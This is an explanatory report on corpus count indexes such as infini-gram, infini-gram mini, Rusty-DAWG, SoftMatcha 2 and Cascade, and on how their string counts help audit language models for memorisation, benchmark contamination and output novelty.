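# Corpus count indexes as instruments for auditing language models

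## What a corpus index is and what auditors ask of it

A corpus count index is a data structure that returns how often, and where, a given string occurs in a large body of text. Researchers who study language models build these indexes over pretraining corpora, the text on which models first learn to predict language, usually trillions of tokens long. Anyone with access to an index can look up a sentence without running the model and see, within milliseconds or a few seconds, how many times it appears in the training text.

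In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) took sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six well-known novels and used a public index called infini-gram to count each one in two public corpora. The corpora were OLMo-mix, on which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained its OLMo 2 models, and the Pile, on which the research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia models. A sentence from *Moby Dick* occurred about a hundred times in OLMo-mix and about ten times in the Pile. A sentence from the Sherlock Holmes stories occurred five times in OLMo-mix and fourteen times in the Pile. Each query took about thirty milliseconds.

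The counts from the two corpora agreed very little. Across 747 sentences, their rank correlation was 0.15, where 1 means the same ordering in both corpora and 0 means no relation. Both corpora certainly contain all six novels, which someone could have guessed knowing only that the makers had collected text from the web. The number of copies is harder to guess, and it differs between model families.

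An auditor might hope to learn from such a number whether OLMo 2 has memorised the *Moby Dick* sentence and can recite it. If the string is a test question, copies in the training text may have inflated the model's score. If the model wrote the string, the count may help show whether the passage is new and, if it is not, where it came from. If the string comes from a user's prompt, a count of zero may mean that the prompt is unlike anything in the training text. How far a count can answer these questions depends on what happens to text during training.

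### Tokens, loss and the stages of training

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits the text, and different tokenizers split it differently, so token counts are comparable only when they come from the same tokenizer. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) lists OLMo-mix at 3.90 trillion tokens and 3.48 trillion words, or about 1.1 tokens per word. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation page lists the same 3.08 billion documents at 4.58 trillion tokens, because infini-gram uses Meta's Llama 2 tokenizer.

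During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the actual next token. The loss, which measures the model's error, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. A low average loss over a sentence means that the model predicted the sentence well. Training on a sentence lowers its loss, so auditors look at loss for signs that a model was trained on a text. Low loss is hard to interpret, however, because plain wording also lowers it.

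Developers train language models in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages for the base models of Ai2's Olmo 3 family. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens, most of them from ordinary sources such as web pages. Midtraining adds 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering. The third stage adds 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents to teach the model to handle long inputs. In post-training, the developers then tune the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check. Pretraining supplies by far the most text, and in OLMo 2 it took 90 to 95 percent of the computation for the base model. An index of the pretraining corpus therefore covers nearly all the training text by volume, but it omits text from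 later stages unless its builders add it.

### N-grams

An n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive tokens or words; "born in London" is a 3-gram of words. Counting n-grams is the oldest way to build a language model. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) traces the n-gram model to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and gives its formula as a ratio of two counts:

$$P(w_i \mid w_{i-n+1},\dots,w_{i-1}) = \frac{\text{count}(w_{i-n+1},\dots,w_{i-1},w_i)}{\text{count}(w_{i-n+1},\dots,w_{i-1})}$$

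Suppose "born in" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus and "born in London" 40 times. A 3-gram model then estimates the probability that "London" follows "born in" as 40/1,000, or 4 percent. The model consists only of such counts, so it needs no training.

The model's weakness is the choice of *n*. With a small *n* the model ignores most of the context, and it can produce a sentence that puts London in India. With a large *n* the counts fall to zero, because most sentences people write are new. *Deep Learning for Physicists* illustrates this with Google searches from December 2023. "I was born in London and studied at Queen Mary" had no exact match, though it is true of tens of thousands of people, while "I am a spy" had 1.26 million. A web search engine is cruder than a corpus index, but in both, zero is the normal count for an ordinary sentence of ten words or so. When a long string occurs a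 hundred times, people have usually copied it, as publishers and websites copy *Moby Dick*.

### What auditing means here

In this report, auditing a model means examining what went into it and how that affects what comes out. The purpose is usually to check a claim, for example that a benchmark score reflects ability or that an output is original. Auditors are often outsiders, but developers also audit their own models.

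Corpus counting is a model-free method, meaning that it uses only the corpus and the text under study. It does not use the model's weights, its activations (the numbers the network computes between input and output) or its gradients (the rates at which the loss would change with each weight). In reinforcement learning, "model-free" instead describes an algorithm that learns how to act without a model of how its environment will respond, though such an algorithm may well train a large neural network.

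Model-internal methods read or change a model's weights or activations to find out how it computes an output. Most belong to mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. They contrast it with behavioural evaluation, which looks only at what a model does. Many audits combine approaches. For example, Nik Khah counted sentences without a model, then ran OLMo 2 and Pythia to measure their loss on the same sentences.

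Counting is appealing mostly for practical reasons. One index works for every model trained on the corpus, queries need no graphics processors, and a sceptic can repeat them. But a count describes only the text. To find out how training on a hundred copies of a sentence affected a model, an auditor has to examine the model.

Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023) give early worked examples in *The ROOTS Search Tool*. They built a search engine over ROOTS, the 1.6-terabyte corpus for BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research workshop. BLOOM could correctly complete the "To be or not to be" speech from *Hamlet* but failed on a less popular passage from *Macbeth*. A search of the corpus found at least 47 sources for the *Hamlet* text and at least 7 for the *Macbeth* one. This fits the idea that more copies make memorisation more likely, but two quotations are only anecdotal evidence.

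The exact wording of BLOOM's wrong ending to the *Macbeth* passage was novel, since it occurred nowhere in the corpus. The researchers did find dozens of places where "good" and "harm" stood close together, often in the phrase "do more harm than good", and they took these for the likely indirect sources. This guess is reasonable, but an exact count cannot confirm it. The tool was of more practical use in checking for contamination. Searches for benchmark text showed that nobody should evaluate BLOOM on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another in various languages.

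They also asked BLOOM a nonsense question about when the Golden Gate Bridge was moved across Egypt for the second time. BLOOM replied that the first move, from San Francisco to Cairo, took place in the late nineteenth century. The researchers found no such story in the corpus, and no mention of anything else being moved from San Francisco to Cairo. They searched after BLOOM had replied, to check its answer. An auditor could also search for a prompt's phrases in advance, and treat a lack of matches as a warning that the model is about to answer without any text to draw on.

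### The corpora that make this possible

All of this requires the training text. Many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data; such models are called open-weight. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement uses "fully open" for models whose training data, code and weights are all public. *OLMo* (2024), which accompanied the release of Ai2's first OLMo model, noted that pretraining data often stayed unreleased even for open models, and Ai2 built a corpus called Dolma to help fill that gap. Most work with corpus indexes uses a few public corpora and the models trained on them.

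| Corpus | Size in tokens | Models trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (training part) | 383 billion | Pythia, GPT-J, GPT-Neo |
| RedPajama | 1.39 trillion | RedPajama-INCITE |
| DCLM-baseline | 4.34 trillion | DCLM models |
| OLMo-mix-1124 | 4.58 trillion | OLMo 2 |
| Dolma 3 Mix | about 6 trillion | Olmo 3 |

The first four sizes come from infini-gram and use the Llama 2 tokenizer, and the last comes from Ettinger and colleagues. The corpora overlap. DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web pages, makes up 3.71 of the 3.90 trillion tokens that Walsh and colleagues report for OLMo-mix. The rest is code, academic papers, mathematics and Wikipedia. Models in the same family can also differ in how many times they train on a corpus. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters went through OLMo-mix once, and the one with 32 billion parameters went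 through it about one and a half times. *The COUNT* (2026), a paper on language models that use n-gram counts, released counts from the full Dolma 3 pretraining corpus.

The company Together assembled RedPajama to reproduce the private training data of Meta's LLaMA. A count in RedPajama describes the exposure of Together's own models, but it only approximates LLaMA's exposure, and how closely is unknown.

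Outsiders do not have access to the training data of most commercial models. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, complained that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM-2 disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of their data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, checked the flagship models of 30 developers as of September 2024. Four had public training data, and another five had published figures on the overlap between training data and test sets, which the public could not check. An outsider can still count strings in Common Crawl, the public web archive that many developers draw from, but the counts don't show which pages a developer kept, how often it repeated them or what private text it added.

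The models open to a full corpus audit are therefore mid-sized research models. Olmo 3 comes with 7 or 32 billion parameters, and two other fully open families, Apertus and K2-V2, reach 70 billion. It is still unknown whether most of this research's findings hold for the much larger private models.

### A short history of corpus search

Linguists were counting words in electronic corpora long before anyone needed them for language models. Their tools no longer suffice because corpora have grown so much. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) compares the Brown Corpus of 1967, which has a million tokens, with FineWeb-Edu, a recent web corpus that has 1.4 trillion.

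The use of n-gram overlap to audit large language models goes back at least to GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI searched its training data for any run of 13 words that also occurred in a benchmark, to delete the overlapping text before training. A bug left some of that text in, and retraining would have cost too much. The team therefore searched for overlaps again after training and compared GPT-3's scores on whole benchmarks with its scores on the examples that had none. Nobody outside OpenAI could run this check, because they didn't have the corpus.

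In 2023, the ROOTS search tool let anyone look up exact phrases in BLOOM's training text, and What's In My Big Data? offered public counting and search across ten corpora totaling 35 terabytes. With it, Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in RedPajama were duplicates, an early sign that a model can be trained on some texts more often than others.

The following year, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, indexed 5 trillion tokens from Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4, another web corpus. Their engine counts a string of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average, and they opened it to the public through a website and an API. Its main drawback was that the index took up 3.5 times as much disk space as the tokenized text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, reduced the index to 44 percent of the corpus's size, though queries were slower,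 and extended the search to whole monthly crawls of the web.

Work in 2026 has focused mainly on allowing inexact matches. Yoneda and colleagues search 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds while allowing for substituted, added or missing words. In *InfiniSearch*, Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) have a language model suggest related keywords, then look these up with infini-gram in a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens. They report that the indexes from 2023 are either no longer public or must be hosted by users themselves, and that infini-gram's interface is the only public one they know of at this scale. This overlooks infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, which lists all of DCLM-baseline among its searchable corpora. These more flexible tools still look up many exact strings for each query, so their speed depends on how fast an index can find one string among trillions of tokens.

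## How a string is counted in trillions of tokens

Reading the whole corpus to count a string is simple but slow. RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens fill 2.8 terabytes at two bytes each, and a drive that reads 6.7 gigabytes a second needs seven minutes to read them. Storing every count in advance would take too much space. Liu and colleagues estimate that a table of just the 5-grams in a corpus of that size would fill 28 terabytes, and that the 5 trillion tokens they indexed contain at least 2 quadrillion different n-grams of any length. Infini-gram and most of its successors instead sort the corpus once, so that all copies of a string end up next to each other. A program can then find the string much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary.

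### Suffix arrays

A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end. The text "the cat sat the cat ran" has six suffixes, which start at positions 0 to 5. In alphabetical order they are:

| Rank | Position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | cat ran |
| 1 | 1 | cat sat the cat ran |
| 2 | 5 | ran |
| 3 | 2 | sat the cat ran |
| 4 | 3 | the cat ran |
| 5 | 0 | the cat sat the cat ran |

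The middle column (4, 1, 5, 2, 3, 0) is the suffix array. It holds only positions, and the program looks up the words in the text when it needs them. Infini-gram sorts by the numbers that stand for tokens instead of alphabetically, but any fixed order puts the copies of a string next to each other.

To count "the cat", the program finds the start and end of the block of suffixes that begin with those words. It starts in the middle, at rank 3, where the suffix is "sat the cat ran". That sorts before "the cat", so the block must start later. The program then checks rank 5 and rank 4, which both begin with "the cat", so the block starts at rank 4. A similar search finds that the block runs through rank 5, the last in the array, which puts its end boundary at 6. The count is 6 − 4 = 2. Because the program subtracts two boundaries instead of stepping through the copies, a phrase with two million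 copies takes no longer to count than a phrase with two.

The same block gives the distribution of the next word. Of the two suffixes that begin with "the cat", one continues with "ran" and the other with "sat". The string "the cat sat" therefore has a block of length 1, and P(sat | the cat) = 1/2. The block for "the cat" also holds the positions of both copies, 3 and 0, so the program can find the passages directly.

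This method of repeated halving is called binary search, and it works well on large corpora. Finding each boundary in an array of 1.4 trillion entries takes about 40 steps. Each step reads an entry of the array and then the text at the position it gives. The index is far too large for memory, so these reads go to scattered places on the disk, and they take up most of the time. Liu and colleagues made their engine request likely reads in advance, which cut the average delay about fivefold. The length of the string hardly affects the time, since computers usually fetch data in pages of about 4,000 bytes and a string of 1,000 tokens takes up only 2,000. On RedPajama, the engine took 18 milliseconds to count a string of 10 tokens and 19 milliseconds to count one of 1,000.

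Infini-gram stores two bytes for each token and five bytes for each entry of the array, or seven bytes per token. The text has to fit in memory during construction, so the builders split a large corpus into shards, give each shard its own array and add up the counts. The same method combines whole corpora, as long as they use the same tokenizer. If a developer deletes documents from a corpus, an auditor can index the deleted documents alone and subtract their counts from the old ones, which takes much less work than rebuilding the index.

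### The ∞-gram probability

A suffix array can count strings of any length, so Liu and colleagues did not have to fix *n* for their n-gram model. The ∞-gram probability uses the longest ending of the context that occurs in the corpus:

$$P_\infty(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1}) = \frac{\text{count}(s\,w_i)}{\text{count}(s)}$$

Here *s* is the longest ending of the context $w_1 \dots w_{i-1}$ that occurs in the corpus. If the last token of the context is missing from the corpus, *s* is empty and its count is the size of the corpus.

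Suppose the corpus is the six-word text above and the context is "ran the cat". This string never occurs, because "ran" is the last word, so the model drops "ran" and looks up "the cat". That occurs twice, once before "sat" and once before "ran", so each gets a probability of 1/2. Shortening the context like this is called backing off.

The context "sat the cat" occurs once, followed by "ran", so the ∞-gram rule gives "ran" a probability of 1 and "sat" a probability of 0. Older n-gram models would still back off for "sat", because they shorten the context whenever the full string, including the next word, has a count of zero. They would give "sat" the 1/2 that it has after "the cat". But "ran" already has a probability of 1, so the total would exceed 1 unless the model scaled the numbers down. The ∞-gram rule avoids this because its choice of context doesn't depend on the next word. However,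 it can rule out a word on the evidence of a single passage.

Liu and colleagues tested the ∞-gram on held-out documents from the Pile, after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with them. The ∞-gram gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for a 5-gram model. When the corpus contained only one continuation of the context, the prediction was right 75 percent of the time. Half of the matched contexts were six tokens or shorter. The model was good at finishing words and stock phrases but poor at recalling facts, such as how a name begins.

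Infini-gram returns the matched ending and its count along with the probability. An auditor should read all three, because a probability of 1 can come from one occurrence or from thousands.

### The FM-index

Pointers take up five of infini-gram's seven bytes per token. Xu and colleagues removed most of them, and compressed the text as well, by using an FM-index, a structure that Ferragina and Manzini published in 2000 and that geneticists use to search DNA sequences. It works on single characters. The usual toy text is "banana", followed by an end marker, $, that sorts before every letter:

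| Rank | Position | Suffix | Character before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | $ | a |
| 1 | 5 | a$ | n |
| 2 | 3 | ana$ | n |
| 3 | 1 | anana$ | b |
| 4 | 0 | banana$ | $ |
| 5 | 4 | na$ | a |
| 6 | 2 | nana$ | a |

The last column, read downwards, is "annb$aa", the Burrows-Wheeler transform of the text. The suffix that starts at the beginning of the text has no character before it, so it gets the end marker. The transform contains the same characters as the text, tends to group equal characters together, and can be reversed to recover the original.

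The recovery depends on a rule called the last-to-first mapping. For any character, the first occurrence in the last column is the one that begins the first suffix starting with that character, the second occurrence begins the second such suffix, and so on. At rank 1, for example, the suffix is "a$" and the character before it is the first "n" in the last column. The first suffix that starts with "n" is "na$", at rank 5, which is "a$" with that "n" added on the left. The rule holds because suffixes that start with the same letter are sorted by what follows that letter, and so are the rows that have that letter in the last column.

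In symbols, the mapping takes row *i*, whose last-column character is *c*, to row

$$LF(i) = C(c) + \text{occ}(c, i)$$

where C(c) is the number of characters in the text that sort before *c*, and occ(c, i) is the number of times *c* occurs in the column above row *i*. For "banana$", C is 0 for $, 1 for "a", 4 for "b" and 5 for "n".

Backward search applies this formula to both ends of a range, reading the query from its last letter to its first. To count "ana":

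1. The last letter is "a". Three suffixes begin with it, at ranks 1 to 3, so the range starts at 1 and ends just before 4.
2. The next letter to the left is "n". The column has no "n" above row 1 and two above row 4. The new range starts at 5 + 0 = 5 and ends before 5 + 2 = 7. These are the two suffixes that begin with "na".
3. The next letter is "a". The column has one "a" above row 5 and three in all. The range starts at 1 + 1 = 2 and ends before 1 + 3 = 4. Its length is 2, so "ana" occurs twice.

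This count used neither the suffix array nor the original text. The program needs positions only to show where the matches are, so the index can keep just a sample of the array. Suppose it keeps every third entry, at ranks 0, 3 and 6. The match at rank 3 is in the sample, with position 1. The match at rank 2 isn't, so the program uses the last-to-first mapping to go from rank 2 to rank 6, which is one character further left in the text. Rank 6 is in the sample, with position 2, so the match is at position 3. Xu and colleagues keep every 32nd entry, so they need at most 32 steps. They also keep every 64th entry of the reverse list, from positions to ranks, which lets the program rebuild any passage by reading it backwards.

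A structure called a wavelet tree compresses the last column and makes it quick to count characters in it. For "annb$aa", its top level could store a 0 for each "a" and a 1 for anything else, giving 0111100. The number of "a"s above row 5 is then the number of zeros in the first five bits, which is 1. Lower levels separate the remaining characters, and frequent characters get shorter codes. In Xu and colleagues' corpora, the tree takes about 2.1 bits per byte of text, or 26 percent of the original size. The sampled arrays bring the whole index to 44 percent.

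The smaller index is slower to search because backward search takes a step for every character, and each step reads the disk in several places. On DCLM-baseline, infini-gram mini took 0.4 seconds for a string of 10 characters, 2.9 seconds for 100 and 25 seconds for 1,000. An audit of a few hundred sentences is still easy at that speed, but an audit of millions of strings needs many machines or a different index.

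### The suffix automaton

To measure how much of an output is copied, an auditor needs to find, for each token, the longest passage ending there that also occurs in the corpus. Infini-gram can do this by trying contexts of different lengths, but each search in RedPajama takes 135 milliseconds. Processing a document's tokens in order reduces this to 20 milliseconds per token, because a match can grow by at most one token at a time.

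Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, built an index specifically for this task. It is a suffix automaton, a network of states joined by arcs labeled with tokens. The paths from the starting state spell out exactly the strings that occur in the corpus. The program reads the model's output one token at a time and follows the matching arc. If there is none, it takes a failure arc to the state for a shorter ending of the current match and tries again.

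For the corpus "the cat sat the cat ran" and the output "sat the cat sat", the first three words follow three arcs, and the match grows from 1 to 2 to 3. "sat the cat" has no arc for "sat", so the program takes a failure arc to "the cat" and follows the arc for "sat" from there. The longest match ending at the last word is therefore "the cat sat". The program finds the four lengths, 1, 2, 3 and 3, without rereading any of the output.

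To save space, Rusty-DAWG merges any chain of states with only one way forward into a single arc that refers to a stretch of the corpus. This leaves about 0.18 states and 0.97 arcs per token of the Pile. Merrill and colleagues also added a count to each state. A string occurs as many times as there are paths from its state to the end of the automaton, so one pass over the finished automaton can compute each state's count by adding up the counts of the states that follow it.

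In theory, the search time depends on the length of the output, not the size of the corpus. In practice, Rusty-DAWG took 1 to 10 milliseconds per token when reading from slow disks. Infini-gram took 12 milliseconds per token on the Pile, but on different hardware, so the practical gain is uncertain and may be small. The automaton also takes up far more space.

### Fewer disk reads and faster construction

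SoftMatcha 2, by Yoneda and colleagues, is mainly a tool for approximate search, but it relies on many exact lookups. It makes these faster by limiting the length of the query. Its staged array needs one disk read per lookup, whereas infini-gram needs dozens. The array stores the token sequences themselves, up to the maximum query length, next to each other in sorted order, and keeps a copy of every *B*-th entry in memory.

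With the cat text, a maximum length of two words and *B* = 3, the sorted entries are "cat ran", "cat sat", "ran", "sat the", "the cat" and "the cat". Memory holds "cat ran" and "sat the", the entries at ranks 0 and 3. To find "the cat", the program first compares it with these two entries, which shows that it can only come after "sat the". The program then loads the block from rank 3 to rank 5 in a single read and finds the phrase.

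On FineWeb-Edu's 1.4 trillion tokens, the staged array finished 95 percent of exact searches for strings of at most 10 tokens within 0.34 milliseconds, compared with 11.05 milliseconds for infini-gram on the same machine. The array stores the tokens themselves many times over, so it took up 56 terabytes before compression and 21.6 after. The length limit also makes it a poor choice for checking whether a corpus contains a whole paragraph.

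Construction time also matters, because every new corpus or tokenizer requires a new index. *Cascade* (Khan and Pandey, 2026) moves the sorting to a graphics processor (GPU) and uses prefix doubling, which avoids comparing long stretches of text. This method first sorts the suffixes of the cat text by one word, which leaves positions 1 and 4 tied on "cat" and positions 0 and 3 tied on "the". It then breaks ties by the rank of the suffix one word further on. After "cat", position 4 has "ran" and position 1 has "sat", so 4 comes first. Positions 0 and 3 both continue with "cat" and stay tied. The next round uses the suffixes two words further on, which begin with "sat" for position 0 and "ran" for position 3, so 3 comes before 0. Each round doubles the length of text by which the suffixes are sorted. Cascade sorts by 16 tokens in the first round, so even the longest repeat in the Pile, 2.2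 million tokens, needs only about 18 more rounds.

Looking up the ranks of suffixes elsewhere in the corpus normally requires a table of all the ranks in memory. Cascade instead groups the suffixes by their opening tokens and sends each rank directly to the group that uses it next. Each group fills its own part of the final array. On one server, Cascade indexed C4's 198 billion tokens in 23 minutes and a deduplicated Pile of 238 billion in 37, while Infini-gram's program took 104 and 134 minutes. That server's memory would limit Cascade to about 420 billion tokens at a time, so a trillion-token corpus would still have to be split into shards.

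Khan and Pandey also point out that infini-gram's program compares only the first 50,000 tokens of two suffixes when it merges sorted blocks, and all seven test corpora contain longer repeats. The array can therefore be slightly out of order. This should not affect counts of shorter strings, because their copies are still grouped together in the array. Cascade's counts matched infini-gram's in every test.

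Cascade searches its index in a way similar to the staged array. It keeps the first 8 or 16 tokens of every 32nd suffix (every 128th for the largest corpora) in GPU memory and uses them to narrow each search to a short stretch of the full suffix array. Queries can be any length because the full array is still available. For batches of up to a million strings, the median speedup over infini-gram was 10.8 to 15.2 times with the array on disk and 15.7 to 32.6 times with everything in memory. These figures measure throughput for bulk audits and don't show how long a user would wait for a single answer.

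### What the designs cost

Published comparisons can overstate the size of an index. Xu and colleagues put infini-gram's index at 6 times the size of the text and Rusty-DAWG's at 29 times. Infini-gram points only to whole tokens and uses seven bytes for each, so its index of the Pile's 383 billion tokens takes up 2.7 terabytes, about twice the 1.3 terabytes of text. A factor of 6 would fit a suffix array that points to every byte, with a five-byte pointer stored alongside each byte of text. For Rusty-DAWG, Merrill and colleagues' figure of 29 is in bytes per token, and a token in the Pile covers nearly four bytes of text. Their 30 shards of 327 gigabytes each add up to about 8 times the size of the text.

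| Index | Size relative to the text | Construction | Time to count a string |
|---|---|---|---|
| infini-gram | about 2 | 1.4 trillion tokens in 48 hours on one machine | about 20 ms at any length |
| infini-gram mini | 0.44 | 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one machine | 0.4 s for 10 characters, 25 s for 1,000 |
| Rusty-DAWG | about 8 | 334 billion tokens in 24 hours on 30 machines | 1 to 10 ms per token |
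| SoftMatcha 2 | 3.2 | 1.4 trillion tokens in 54 hours on one machine | 0.34 ms at the 95th percentile, short strings only |
| Cascade | about 2 | 238 billion tokens in 37 minutes on one GPU server | tested in batches only |

The times are only a rough guide because the machines differ. The index sizes are more reliable, and they determine which corpora are practical to index. Xu and colleagues estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte of text, would take 1,200 machine-days. At 44 percent of the text's size, the index would need about 440 terabytes, while a token-level suffix array would need roughly 2,000.

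### Which questions each index can answer

All five designs can count an exact string. The count is the number of positions where the string occurs, so a document that contains it several times is counted several times. This is explicit in the documentation for Infini-News, a service that uses an FM-index to search news articles. Infini-News users can also limit a count to articles from particular crawl years.

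The two public services differ in where a match can begin and end. Infini-gram splits the query into tokens first, so a search for "a" counts the word but not the letter inside other words. Infini-gram mini matches characters, so its count for "cat" includes the "cat" in "scatter".

Both services can also retrieve documents. The user first requests the block of matches, then picks ranks from it to see the surrounding text. With a suffix array this takes little extra work, because the block already contains the positions. Infini-gram mini has to rebuild the text, which takes up to 2 seconds for a 100-byte snippet and 4.5 seconds for a 3,000-byte one.

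Only infini-gram's service offers next-token distributions, for a fixed context or by the ∞-gram rule. If the context occurs more than 1,000 times, the service samples 1,000 occurrences, so a token that follows the context once in 10,000 times will usually be missing from the result. The probability of one particular next token is exact because it uses full counts of the context and of the context plus that token, so that query is better for a rare continuation. A user of infini-gram mini can get the same probability by making the two counts separately, but cannot list all the continuations. Rusty-DAWG returns a length and a count for each token of a text, which suits work on copying and novelty.

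Infini-gram can also count how often two strings occur near each other. Users join strings with AND and OR, and OR binds more tightly than AND, the reverse of the usual convention in logic. By default, neighbouring terms may be up to 100 tokens apart, and users can raise this limit to 1,000.

Jia, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, used the full 1,000-token window to answer medical exam questions. For each possible diagnosis, they counted how often it appeared in Dolma and how often it appeared near each of the patient's symptoms. They chose the diagnosis that appeared near the symptoms most often relative to its overall frequency. This method correctly answered 46.7 percent of 719 five-option questions, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Because infini-gram matches tokens exactly, they had to add variants of each term with different spacing and capital letters.

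Co-occurrence counts are less dependable than plain counts because they are estimates when the terms are common. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, the service examines a random 50,000 of the documents that contain it, a limit users can raise to 500,000. Infini-gram's documentation warns that this sampling can produce a count of zero for simple pairs such as "birds AND oil", which certainly occur together somewhere in trillions of tokens. If the service sampled one in a thousand documents for each word independently, only about one in a million of the documents with both words would be in both samples. Each response indicates whether the count is approximate, and an auditor should check this before concluding that two terms never occur together. According to infini-gram's *Python Package* page, people who run the software themselves can raise these limits as far as their computers allow,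 but they have to store the index, which takes up about 32 terabytes for OLMo-mix.

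## What counts as a match, and what a count says about exposure

An index returns the exact-match count, which is the number of positions where a string occurs unchanged in the indexed corpus. Auditors usually want a different number. To learn how widely a text has spread, they need the copies in every form, including those with different punctuation or spelling. To learn about a model, they need its exposure, the number of times it met the text in training. Exposure also depends on which data the developer used and how often training went through them. A rough formula connects the three:

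$$E(x) \approx \sum_{k} r_k \sum_{v \in V(x)} c_k(v)$$

Here E(x) is the model's exposure to a text x, and V(x) is the set of forms in which the text occurs. The count c_k(v) is the number of exact matches for form v in the corpus for training stage k, and r_k is the average number of times the model went through that corpus.

Suppose a sentence occurs in a corpus ten times with straight quotation marks and four times with curly ones. A search for the straight form returns 10, but the sentence occurs 14 times, and a model trained for one and a half passes over the corpus processed it about 21 times. To estimate that exposure from the search, the auditor has to guess the variants and look up the number of passes in the developer's documentation.

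### Variants of the same text

An index treats straight and curly quotation marks as different characters, though readers hardly notice the difference. A capital letter, a missing comma, a line break mid-sentence or a renamed variable in code also makes a new string.

Tokenisation can make a search miss text that visibly matches the query. Infini-gram's documentation shows "University of Washington" as three tokens, the first being "University" with a space before it. When the name begins a line or follows an opening bracket or quotation mark, there is no space, so the tokeniser uses a different token and the search misses that copy. A query that stops mid-word also fails. Because "Washington" is a single token, "University of Washingt" cannot match part of it and returns fewer matches than the full name. Infini-gram mini avoids both problems by comparing characters, but it is still case-sensitive.

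An auditor can recover some copies by leaving out the first word and final punctuation mark of a sentence. They can also count likely variants separately and add the results, as Jia and colleagues did with the spacing and capitals of medical terms. Counting variants soon becomes impractical for whole sentences, because three places with two possible forms each already give eight strings, and nobody can list every typing error.

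Near-copies are common enough to matter. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) studied sequences that occur more than once in the Pile. Almost 30 percent also had at least one near-copy with at most four tokens replaced, and 10 percent had as many near-copies as exact copies.

In *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), the same researchers measured how much near-copies contribute to memorisation. They inserted artificial 100-token sequences into the training data of four small models, then tested how well they could tell these from similar sequences they had left out. A copy with 10 random tokens replaced had 0.60 to 0.65 times the effect of an exact copy, and one with 50 replaced still had 0.13 to 0.19 times the effect.

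Shilov and colleagues also searched SlimPajama, a corpus whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. A sequence with 1,000 exact copies there had, on average, 3,000 more copies that differed in about a tenth of their tokens. They estimate that each of these near-copies has 0.6 to 0.8 times the effect of an exact copy. If the effects simply add up, an index count of 1,000 corresponds to the effect of roughly 2,800 to 3,400 exact copies.

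### Choosing the length of the string

A longer string is more specific to its source but gives copies more chances to differ. Nik Khah took twelve passages from the middle of six novels, extended each from 6 to 40 words, and counted its matches in OLMo-mix at every length. For most passages, the count stayed the same up to 40 words, which suggests that the matches came from copies of the whole book. For a minority, the count fell to a tenth or less past 25 words, where the copies began to differ in formatting. One passage's count fell to zero by the tenth word. A paragraph of 140 words typically had no matches.

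Adding whole words to a search string can never raise its count, because every copy of the longer string contains the shorter one. A sudden drop shows where the copies diverge. Nik Khah settled on sentences of 10 to 16 words. To estimate the number of copies of a paragraph, an auditor can count several such sentences separately. If each appears about a hundred times, the corpus probably contains about a hundred copies of the paragraph. The auditor can read the text around a few matches to check whether the sentences occur together.

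A sentence's count also depends on where in the book it appears. Nik Khah skipped the first and last tenth of each novel because people often quote famous openings. Sentences from the middle of the books typically had tens of copies in OLMo-mix, while twelve famous lines had a median of 1,192. A count for an opening line is accurate for the line but greatly overstates how many copies of the novel the corpus contains.

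### Checking a zero

A count of zero may mean that the text is absent, that every copy differs slightly from the query, or that the query failed. According to Infini-gram's documentation, requests sometimes fail. A failed request returns an error message instead of a count, and a carelessly written program may record this as zero. Nik Khah therefore starts each batch of queries with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. If that query returns zero, the program does not save the results.

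This check shows that the index is working, but not that the other queries are in the right form. Sixty-two of the sentences that Nik Khah sampled from the six novels returned zero matches in OLMo-mix, although the corpus certainly contains the novels. A stricter check would use a known sentence with length and punctuation similar to the queries. Repeating a failed query with a shorter piece from its middle also helps. If the piece returns fifty matches, the auditor should read some of them before calling the sentence absent.

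Exact matching of whole documents is nearly useless because a single changed character produces a count of zero. Researchers instead look for shorter pieces of text. According to slides from a talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, OpenAI checked GPT-4's data for shared strings of 50 characters, and Meta checked Llama 3's for shared runs of 8 tokens.

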